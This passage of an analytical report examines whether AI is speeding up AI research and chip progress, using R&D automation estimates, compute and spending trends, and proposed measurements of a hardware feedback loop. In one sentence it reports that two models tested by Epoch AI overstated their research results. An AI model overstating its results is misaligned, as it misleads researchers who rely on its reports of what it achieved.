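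A faster trend can also come from a single new idea. Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. People developed reasoning models before AI did much AI research.

### How much research AI can do

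Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from about 1 percent in March. Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce this estimate. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while people still had most of the ideas that mattered, so the estimate does not measure Claude's share of the progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

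OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

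Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figure leaves out everything they thought an agent couldn't do. It also doesn't measure how much time the agents saved. If a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, a 46 percent success rate saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5, or about 0.9 hours per task, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast at such tasks. The trend could understate progress, because researchers probably delegate harder tasks as the agents improve.

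Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested something closer to original research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method. The test covered only one problem, and the models worked without a researcher to steer them, whereas AI companies now mostly use AI with one. The results still suggest that agents are much better at carrying out research than at finding new methods.

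### The missing estimate for hardware

Cunningham and colleagues hold the supply of chips fixed in their estimate and leave hardware research for a later version of the model. Their chain is easy to extend roughly, though. Historically, chips have improved by about 5 percent for every 1 percent increase in research effort, so the return to research is about 5 instead of 1. Better chips provide more training compute for the same money, and this affects the index just as better algorithms do. The chip technology loop would then sustain itself if each extra point made hardware research

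1 ÷ (5 × 6.5) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percent more productive. If the software loop really stands at 0.56, hardware research would need to supply only the missing 0.44, which takes a gain of about 1.4 percent per point.

These thresholds are low, but nobody knows whether chip research meets them. No chip company has published a measurement of how much more its engineers achieve with each new AI model. The gain has to apply to all hardware research, including test wafers and laboratory work, so AI that only writes circuit code faster might not raise overall research productivity by even 1 percent. Neither these thresholds nor the conditions for explosive growth specify how long each trip round the loop takes.

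### Chips per dollar and chips in total

Any effect of AI on chip technology should eventually appear in how much computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years.

Growth in performance per dollar shows no clear acceleration. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most of the spending. When growth comes in steps like this, the measured rate depends on where the measurement starts, and it would take several more chip generations to see whether the steps are getting larger. Performance per dollar also depends on what sellers can charge. It would rise without any change in technology if a competitor forced Nvidia to cut its profit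 margin.

AI agents have had little chance to affect these figures. Nvidia began developing Rubin in early 2023, two years before Claude Code existed, and Blackwell is at least as old. Agents may have helped with the final checks on Rubin, but engineers did the main design with older tools. The chips on sale today therefore provide little evidence of what AI can now do for chip design.

AI's effect on chip progress might be hard to see even when it arrives. If AI made hardware research 20 percent more productive and chips improved 20 percent faster as a result, a dollar would buy 2.6 times as much computing power after two years instead of 2.2 times. The arrival of Blackwell alone changed the figure by more than this difference.

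The number of chips has grown much faster than their quality, but growth in their number has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts the growth of the stock of installed chips at about 3.3-fold a year. The stock can't grow faster than sales forever, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

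### What money has bought

Most of the growth in computing power comes from spending. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must be growing by

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68

or 68 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 56 percent of the growth and better value for 44 percent. The two rates cover slightly different periods, so the split is approximate. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110 percent in the year to October 2026, which suggests that spending has recently grown faster than this.

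The effects of automation would mostly appear in the 44 percent, as better designs or cheaper production. But chips have become better value for decades without AI engineers or humanoid robots, so only a faster improvement than usual would be evidence of those effects, and the figures don't show one.

Some of the growth in supply also came from existing factories. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the industry was making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and that fabs can switch to new designs fairly easily. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. The industry can make this switch only once, which may be part of why growth has slowed.

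An AI company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if the company buys a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company could therefore double its supply by outbidding other users, even if no one built another chip.

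The revenue of the leading AI companies has been growing at an increasing rate. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This financial loop is the clearest feedback in the data so far. It would slow if investors lost confidence or if chipmakers could not expand fast enough, regardless of what AI could do in a laboratory.

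### How much faster hardware would matter

If algorithms explain most of AI's progress, a faster supply of chips would make less difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the amount of computation used.

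That is not much computation for today's data centres. The largest known one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If each H100 does 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, the site could do 10²⁶ operations in about two days. According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the 10²⁶ figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A commenter there adds that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

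Kaplan's comparison of older models shows how much models can improve without a larger first stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. At 6.5 points for every 2.72-fold increase in compute, that 22-point gain would otherwise have taken about 30 times as much compute. But the gain still required chips for reinforcement learning.

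"Algorithms" in such comparisons also usually covers everything except computing power, including training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares small models trained with data and methods from different years. It finds that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used only 10¹⁹ operations, and the balance may be different in large models.

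The best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year. By a rough calculation, a 49 percent annual improvement in performance per dollar adds about 2.6 of those points through larger training runs. Cheaper computing also pays for more experiments, which add about 1.7 more if they make up two-thirds of research costs. Hardware improvement would then account for about 30 percent of progress. If hardware improved twice as fast, with performance per dollar doubling every ten months instead of every 1.7 years, AI progress as a whole would be about 30 percent faster.

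The estimates behind this are not fully consistent. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, which should add about 10 points a year. Algorithms that triple in efficiency should add another 7, for a total of 17 rather than 14. If outsiders overestimate training compute, as Kaplan says, that could explain the difference. It would also mean that algorithms have improved faster than people thought, which would raise the return to research and lower the 15 percent threshold for the software loop.

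Even so, Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories use only a small part of it for final training runs. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. Counting only the operations in a final run therefore underestimates how many chips it took to find the algorithm.

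Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they pay off. There is evidence that many recent improvements help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Doubling T raises capability to 400. In such a world, a software loop would soon stall without new chips, and robotic chip factories would matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues mention a milder explanation, which is that researchers look for algorithms that suit large models because they expect to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different ones and find them.

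IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's view that progress may speed up rather than stall as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. Whether he is right depends on how well small experiments can predict what works in large models, and the published evidence on this is inconclusive.

### What would show a hardware loop at work

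Growth in chip sales can't distinguish automation from investment. More specific measurements could:

| Measurement | Result that would point to a loop |
|---|---|
| Output of chip engineers working with older and newer AI models, assigned at random | Each extra point on the capabilities index raises hardware research productivity by about 3 percent or more |
| Hardware cycle and engineer hours for successive chips of similar difficulty | Both keep falling as the AI improves |
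| Performance per dollar over several chip generations, without changes in sellers' profit margins | Gains per year increase although research budgets don't |
| Good wafers per month from existing tools | Output rises with each new AI model, without extra tools or staff |
| Human hours needed to build and equip a fab, or to make a robot | They fall fast enough for production to keep growing with a fixed workforce |

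A single good result, such as TSMC's productivity gains of one or two percent or OpenAI's nine-month design of Jalapeño, shows at most that automation works. Evidence of a loop would have to include further gains with each new generation of AI.

Most of the data would have to come from Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and their suppliers, which have commercial reasons to keep it private. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that governments require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between people and computing power. Chipmakers could report the same figures.

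The experiment with engineers could start now and produce results within months, but the measurements on finished chips will take much longer. If Nvidia began designing a chip in January 2026 with that year's agents, and the chip took as long as Rubin did, it would reach volume use in 2030.
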